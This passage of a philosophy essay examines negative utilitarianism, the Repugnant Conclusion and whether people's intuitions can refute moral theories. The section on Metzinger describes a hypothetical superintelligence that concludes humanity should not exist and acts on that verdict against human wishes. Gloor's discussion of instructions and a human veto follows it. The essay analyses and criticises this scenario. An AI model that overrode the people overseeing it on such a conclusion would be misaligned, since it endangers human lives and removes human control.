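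In the plain version, most people seem to object mainly to the deaths. That supports the earlier suspicion that R. N. Smart's readers condemn the ruler more for killing people than for preventing happiness. But lost happiness matters to them too. When the future promised to be wonderful, most people in both countries thought losing it was worse than the deaths of 80% of humanity. Someone who cared only about suffering would have had no reason to change their answer just because the survivors would be happy. However, the utopia also included much less suffering and the survival of human knowledge and culture, so the answers don't show that happiness alone made the difference.

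Schubert and colleagues also surveyed 71 people who named reducing the risk of human extinction and similar catastrophes as their most important cause. Of those who ranked the outcomes as expected, 86% found extinction uniquely bad even without a promised utopia. These respondents are closer to holders of a value than the general public is, but the researchers recruited them because they were already committed to preventing extinction. A much more direct test of whether holders reject the outcome would be to recruit negative utilitarians in the same way and ask them anonymously whether they would use the nurse's device.

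## Does their rejection show that the value is wrong?

Suppose researchers ran that anonymous survey and every negative utilitarian in it refused to use the nurse's device. Their refusal would conflict with their theory, but the refusal might be the mistake. Philosophers disagree about whether to reject the theory or the refusal in such a conflict.

### Revising in both directions

Many moral philosophers use a method that the American political philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with principles she finds plausible and her considered judgements about particular cases. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises whichever she is less sure of, checks the change against everything else she believes, and keeps going until it all fits together.

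Suppose the nurse, taking each claim on its own, is 90% sure that her theory is true and 95% sure that using the device would be wrong. They can't both be true. If her grounds for them are independent, ruling out that combination leaves her confidence in the theory at

(0.9 × 0.05) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.31

and her confidence in the verdict at 0.66, so she should doubt the theory. But suppose she discovers that she would feel the same horror of the device whether or not using it was wrong. The horror is then no evidence, and if she has no other grounds for the verdict, her 95% drops to 50%. The same calculation now puts the theory at 82%. Much therefore depends on whether her reaction is trustworthy.

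### Keeping the principle

When J. J. C. Smart wrote the first edition of his essay on utilitarianism, published in 1961, he was inclined to say "so much the worse for the common moral consciousness" wherever it conflicted with utilitarianism. If the purpose of morality is to promote general happiness, he reasoned, we should discount any moral feeling that gets in the way, since it probably comes from childhood conditioning. Observations in science are usually more secure than the theories they test, but Smart saw no reason why a feeling about one case should be more secure than a feeling about a general principle.

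To show how conditioning might mislead us, Smart imagined a universe with a single inhabitant, who falsely believes that others are in torment and enjoys the thought. He preferred this universe to one whose only inhabitant has the same false belief but grieves over it. The sadist is happy, and there is nobody he could hurt. Smart thought we recoil from him because sadists in our world nearly always do harm, just as someone who got an electric shock whenever he tasted cheese would come to find cheese disgusting.

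Smart also saw that conditioning may equally explain why people approve of utilitarianism, which weakens this argument. By the revised edition of 1973, he had some sympathy for testing principles against cases, because of the case of the sheriff who frames an innocent man. He still couldn't accept the opposite verdict, that the sheriff should let hundreds of people die painfully. He suspected that no ethical system could satisfy every side of our nature, or even one person in all her moods.

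Bernard Williams, who argues against utilitarianism in the other half of the same book, thought philosophers should start with a different question: "do you really accept utilitarianism's way of looking at the question?" A negative utilitarian who calculates that killing everyone would cause more suffering than it prevented reaches the verdict most people want. But she still treats the wrongness of killing everyone as depending on that calculation, and a person could reject her theory for that reason without considering any limit case.

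### Defending the Repugnant Conclusion

Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, accepts the Repugnant Conclusion and argues for it with a shorter variant of Parfit's chain of populations. He starts with a million people at welfare level 100, then raises them all to 101 and adds 99 million people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living. Everyone who would exist in either world has reason to welcome the change. He then puts all 100 million people at level 3, which raises total and average welfare and removes the inequality. If both changes are improvements, the last population is better than the first.

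Huemer treats intuitions as evidence, whereas Smart was at first willing to dismiss reactions to cases. Huemer offers five questions for deciding when to revise an intuition. A "yes" to any of them counts in favour of revising it, though none is decisive. The table gives his answers for the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion and applies the same questions to the elimination argument.

| Question | "The huge, drab population is worse" | "Painlessly killing everyone is wrong" |
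|---|---|---|
| Does it conflict with other firm and widely shared intuitions? | Yes, with the premises of his argument | No, since few people feel sure that only suffering matters |
| Can a bias or mistake explain it? | Yes, several can | Perhaps, if we are too attached to life |
| Do several independent arguments count against it? | Yes | Several favour an empty world, but few favour the killing |
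| Does it lack support from other beliefs? | Yes | No, beliefs about consent and people's plans support it |
| Does a simple theory explain the opposite view? | Yes, the total view | Yes, negative utilitarianism |

The judgment against killing holds up much better than the judgment against the Repugnant Conclusion, so a philosopher can accept that conclusion without having to accept that killing everyone would be right.

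In *Revisionary intuitionism* (2008), Huemer argues that abstract, formal intuitions are often the least vulnerable to bias. This does little to help a negative utilitarian, because "only suffering matters" is not a formal principle like transitivity. One abstract principle that Huemer uses to defend the Repugnant Conclusion also counts against her view. It implies that one world is better than another if everyone who would exist in either has a self-interested reason to prefer it. The inhabitants of Pearce's paradise would presumably rather live there, even with the pinprick, than never exist, so on this principle their world is better than an empty one.

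Torbjörn Tännsjö also accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. In *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020), he allows that an intuition can refute a theory, but only after "cognitive psychotherapy", in which we learn as much as possible about where the intuition came from. Some intuitions disappear in the process, while others remain but no longer seem to be evidence, just as a stick in water still looks bent to someone who understands optics.

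As part of this therapy, Tännsjö describes the two populations in other ways. The excellent lives might belong to a final generation that uses up the Earth's resources, and the modest lives to generations that continue for millions of years. Or the excellent lives might belong to ten billion blue whales, who spend eighty years eating krill without hunger or worry and get 1,000 units of happiness each. The modest lives would then belong to a vastly larger number of ordinary people, who are asleep for a third of their lives, miserable for a third and happy for the rest, and get 1 unit each. He doubts that anyone will find it repugnant to prefer the people.

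Tännsjö's examples do suggest that large numbers and low totals aren't repugnant in themselves. But a reader may prefer the people to the whales because people love, learn and grieve. Tännsjö can't accept that reason, because he thinks only happiness matters. He also concedes that a single case in which no number of modest lives would be better would make the Repugnant Conclusion false, so finding cases in which it seems acceptable can't prove it true.

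### Numbers too large to imagine

Huemer thinks several biases make the Repugnant Conclusion seem false. We may ask which population we would rather belong to, though that is irrelevant. We may imagine a life barely worth living as worse than it is. We are also bad at adding up very small amounts. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people would guess less than a hundred feet.

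Following the philosopher John Broome, Huemer adds that we can't rely on intuitions that require us to grasp very large numbers, since a million and a billion feel much the same. So he recommends using smaller cases. Some people feel that no amount of mild pleasure could be as good as fifty years of ecstasy, but far fewer feel that one second of ecstasy is better than a thousand years of mild pleasure. Huemer takes this difference to show that the first reaction came from failing to imagine a long enough time.

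In *Against Large Number Scepticism*, Mogensen (2022) finds the case for distrusting these intuitions unconvincing, even given the evidence that people respond less and less to each additional life saved. Parfit (2016) admitted that people sometimes misjudge large numbers, for instance when they underestimate what natural selection can achieve in millions of years. But he denied that this is why most of us resist the Repugnant Conclusion. Our belief that no number of barely good lives would be better than many very good ones doesn't come from trying and failing to picture a particular number.

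Parfit's reply is strong but incomplete. A person can say "no number" without having imagined every number, but she may have generalised from the ones she could imagine. Huemer's shrunken case is some evidence that people do this.

Large numbers matter much less to the elimination argument. Suppose twelve contented people live on an island that nobody else will ever visit, they can't have children, and one of them will have a toothache next week. Negative utilitarianism implies that someone who could kill them all painlessly tonight, without harming any other creature, should do so. Anyone can imagine twelve people, but this conclusion seems no easier to accept than it is when the numbers are large.

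### A joint statement

In the 2021 statement *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues), 29 philosophers, economists and other scholars agree that implying the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to make a theory of population ethics inadequate. Many plausible principles imply the conclusion, but the scholars see this as no reason to doubt that ethics exists or makes sense. They add that a theory's other properties also matter and may settle whether it is acceptable.

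The statement neither endorses nor opposes the conclusion, and it leaves open whether avoiding the conclusion counts in a theory's favour. The signatories include Tännsjö, Toby Ord and Johan Gustafsson, who disagree about a great deal, and the reasons for signing vary. Some signatories distrust the intuition, some read the impossibility theorems as arguments for the conclusion, and others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning for anyone to evaluate the conclusion. These reasons don't form a single case, since the conclusion can't be both true and too ill-defined to assess.

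Zuber and colleagues also report that Parfit, late in his career, called his earlier reasoning about the conclusion a "mistake". He had come to think that nobody can reject a strong argument merely because its conclusion seems implausible.

If so, negative utilitarianism isn't automatically disqualified because it implies that killing everyone could be right, though that implication may still be evidence against it. How much it counts depends partly on how strong the arguments for the theory are, and few people find the claim that only suffering matters as hard to deny as the steps in Huemer's argument.

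### Cases too strange to judge

The nurse's device is also unrealistic. A reader who accepts that nobody will be frightened, that nothing can go wrong and that no life will ever evolve again may still react as if these things were in doubt. One argument in the joint statement is that a theory's implications for choices we might really face may matter more than its implications for impossible ones.

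Someone who ignores unrealistic cases must ignore them on both sides. They would also have to ignore Magnus Vinding's argument against classical utilitarianism, in which someone creates a hell to give a trillion blissful people slightly more pleasure.

A critic can also replace the device with a case closer to ordinary life. An elderly patient on the nurse's ward is contented, has no family and will have a few headaches before he dies in his sleep next year. She could give him a painless overdose tonight that no doctor would detect. If nobody else would suffer more as a result, her theory requires it. She knows hospitals and patients well, so she can't easily blame her refusal on the strangeness of the case, though she might still doubt that nobody would find out.

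### A machine that thinks we should not exist

Both the patient and the islanders would presumably prefer to live. In Metzinger's thought experiment about benevolent artificial anti-natalism, a superintelligence concludes that this preference is the problem.

The machine surpasses human beings at every kind of thinking, including moral thinking, and people accept it as an authority on ethics. It respects their interests and the values they originally gave it, so this is not a story about a machine with the wrong goals. It has already been helping them with politics and social planning. Its reasoning about their existence goes roughly as follows:

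1. Sentient creatures suffer, and have their preferences frustrated, far more often than they could discover for themselves, because evolution built self-deception into their nervous systems.
2. People want as much happiness as possible, but biological creatures almost never reach even a neutral balance over their lives.
3. Suffering is not simply happiness in reverse, because it involves an urgent need for change and a loss of control. People dimly recognise this when they feel that helping someone in pain is more urgent than making a contented person happier.
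4. So people implicitly value minimising suffering even more highly than maximising happiness.
5. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
6. So non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth.

The machine also knows that humans can't accept this conclusion because of what Metzinger calls existence bias: "we will simply do almost anything to prolong our own existence". He says that when people are uncertain, they treat survival as the default goal even if it conflicts with reason, because evolution made it a biological imperative. He connects this bias with the craving for existence that the Buddha described.

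The story ends with the machine deciding "to act benevolently". Metzinger does not say what it does, but he notes that anti-natalists generally do not call for killing. He expects that humans would declare war on the machine anyway. The machine has no existence bias and would end its own existence if it saw good reason to.

Metzinger claims only that a purely ethical machine could conceivably reach such a view. He doesn't predict any of this, and he allows that the first step might be false, or that we might make it false. Meditation, drugs or changes to the brain might make human lives worth living, perhaps with the machine's help. But he adds that wild animals would still suffer even if every human became a "vegan Buddha".

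The first two steps are stipulations, so the story gives no evidence about how good or bad real lives are. The fifth step is true, but nobody enjoys not existing either.

Existence bias would also make people cling to life whether their lives were good or bad. If Metzinger is right about the bias, people's attachment to life gives them little reason to think that life is good and no reason to think that it is bad. Ruth's gladness was poor evidence for the same reason, since the alteration pleases almost everyone.

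The bias also explains less than it seems to, because it concerns a person's own survival, and a peaceful end to childbearing need not shorten anyone's life. People who would still object may have other evolved attachments, such as a love of children, or they may care about what later generations would enjoy and achieve. Metzinger would need a separate argument to dismiss each of these reasons.

### The machine's instructions

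Gloor finds existence bias plausible but thinks the thought experiment leaves out the decisive detail, which is how people told the machine to do ethics. The makers of a machine with ethical goals would first have to decide what they meant by "ethics". He cites the writer Brian Tomasik, who compares expecting AI to solve ethics with expecting mathematics to solve it, because the answer depends on what the makers put into the machine.

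If the machine's makers told it to learn people's values from their choices, it would infer that people value living and having children, because they choose to do both. It could never classify those choices as biased. A machine told instead to work out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent could identify biases, but only after someone had decided how to resolve the conflicts within each person. For example, if a woman wants to live and also wants less suffering in the world, the makers' instructions would determine which wish the machine treated as the error.

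Gloor then asks whether we would allow the machine to reach Metzinger's conclusion, or veto it in advance and refuse to question the wish to go on existing. People have had terrible moral blind spots before, and he worries that a veto might protect another. He also worries that, without a veto, the inquiry might arrive at "progress" unrelated to anything we now care about.

People could choose something between these options by listening to the machine's whole case but forbidding it to act without their agreement. That would protect them from a mistaken machine, but it would cause delay if the machine were right.

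### Is our aversion to pain any more reliable?

Metzinger's machine treats people's intuition that suffering is urgent as evidence of what they value most, but their love of life as a bias. Evolution produced both, since an animal that ignored burns or didn't mind dying would have left fewer descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits our attachment to life, it should also discredit our aversion to pain.

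A defender of the machine can answer that we learn that pain is bad by being in pain, not from an instinct. Ruth doesn't need any theory to know that there is something bad about the pain from her nerve. Her wish to be alive in ten years, by contrast, concerns something she isn't experiencing. This is the best reason for treating the two differently, and it seems to hold even given the evolutionary explanation.

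But Ruth's experience supports much less than the machine's conclusion. It may show her that this pain is bad for her now, though it can't show that pain is the only bad thing or that preventing a stranger's headache could justify her death. Pleasure also seems good to most people while they feel it, so the same kind of evidence supports classical utilitarianism equally well, unless Knutsson is right that no experience rises above neutral.

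The machine needs a general principle to get from "pain is bad" to "only suffering matters", and people's reasons for believing that principle also have evolutionary and cultural causes. Beckstead argues in *On the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future* that moral intuitions are less reliable than we might hope. He points to the absurd practices that past societies accepted, to psychological experiments and to deep inconsistencies in common moral beliefs. Those societies justified their practices with principles, so their record is a reason to distrust principles too.

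If doubts of this kind lower the nurse's initial confidence in her theory to 50%, and her initial confidence in the verdict is also 50%, then by her earlier calculation each has only a one in three chance of being true. The remaining third is the chance that her theory is false but using the device still wouldn't be wrong. Debunking both the theory and the verdict leaves her with no good reason to use the device, since she couldn't undo the result.

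### What holders would want after reflection

The nurse might set aside both her present theory and her present horror, and ask what she would think if she knew everything relevant and had reflected properly. This is appealing because what people care about now can rest on a mistake. For example, a man who wants his puppy to be happy would stop wanting that if he learned that it was an unfeeling robot.

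Some philosophers go further and hold that what is valuable for a person is whatever she would value after ideal reflection. Joe Carlsmith, who has been drawn to this view, objects that there are many ways to idealise a person and that they may give different results. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or errors of logic, but reliably turns altruists into egoists. If an altruist's ideal self has read everything, she has read the novel and is now an egoist. The altruist might think the novel had brainwashed her ideal self, who would think it had given her insight. The result could also depend on the order in which a person learns things, even if she eventually learns all of them.

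The nurse could face the same problem. One version of her spends a century with people in the worst pain humans can feel, and then meets people who are glad to have lived. Another version meets the same people in the opposite order. Both end up with the same information, but the first might use the device and the second might destroy it.

She could decide between them by asking which kind of reflection she trusts now. But she may have conflicting views about that too, and it isn't clear why her present opinions about reflection should have authority over everything else she cares about. Asking which kind her ideal self would trust is circular. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would elect.

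Carlsmith allows that different kinds of reflection might converge, or at least agree on some things. He doubts, for example, that many of his possible ideal selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could. If nearly every reasonable way of reflecting led the nurse to reject the device, she would have good reason to reject it, even if her ideal selves disagreed about much else. But Carlsmith thinks people may have to choose their values to some extent, not only discover them. When a friend worried that his own ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow such a self.

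### Moral truths and personal attitudes

What a holder's rejection proves depends on whether there are moral truths. A moral realist thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes or feels. For a realist, the rejection is evidence about whether the value is wrong. It is stronger evidence if it comes from someone careful who was inclined to say the opposite, as a negative utilitarian is when she refuses the device. It is weaker if many people are repeating what they all learned from the same source. Even if everyone rejected or accepted the outcome after long reflection, they could all be mistaken.

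Tännsjö takes this view, since he assumes that questions about populations have true and false answers. Smart did not. He thought a person's ultimate moral principles express her attitudes, and that two clear-headed people might have different ones. Attitudes can still be inconsistent. As he put it, "Boo to snakes" fits with "Boo to reptiles" but not with "Hurrah for reptiles".

On Smart's view, if the nurse still rejects the device after thorough reflection, her theory is a bad description of what she values, not a false claim like a mistake about chemistry. It leaves out some attitude of hers, perhaps one against killing people without their consent. Her rejection settles the matter for her more firmly than it would for a realist, because there is no further truth that her attitudes could fail to match. But it doesn't settle the matter for a colleague who has reflected just as carefully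 and would calmly use the device.

Metzinger also denies that there are moral facts, which makes it harder for him to call our love of life a bias. He can't say, as a realist could, that the bias leads people away from the truth, so he has to say that it leads them away from their own best interest. But if a woman's wish to live is among her strongest and most stable attitudes, it presumably helps determine what is in her interest. To call that wish an error, he has to give her other attitudes more authority, and on his view no moral fact requires that ranking.

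*The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* raises the opposite possibility. Scott Alexander writes that our horror at every theory's extremes is a problem only for subjectivists like him, and that people who believe in real moral facts can "just do the thing that's actually ethical". This is harder than he suggests, because they still have to find out what is ethical, using many of the same principles and reactions that conflict in everyone else.

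The two views differ most when people who hold the value disagree. If the nurse would destroy the device and her equally thoughtful colleague would use it, a realist thinks at least one of them has made a mistake, and more argument might reveal it. If values rest only on attitudes, there may be no mistake to find, though the nurse would still have good reason to keep the device away from her colleague.
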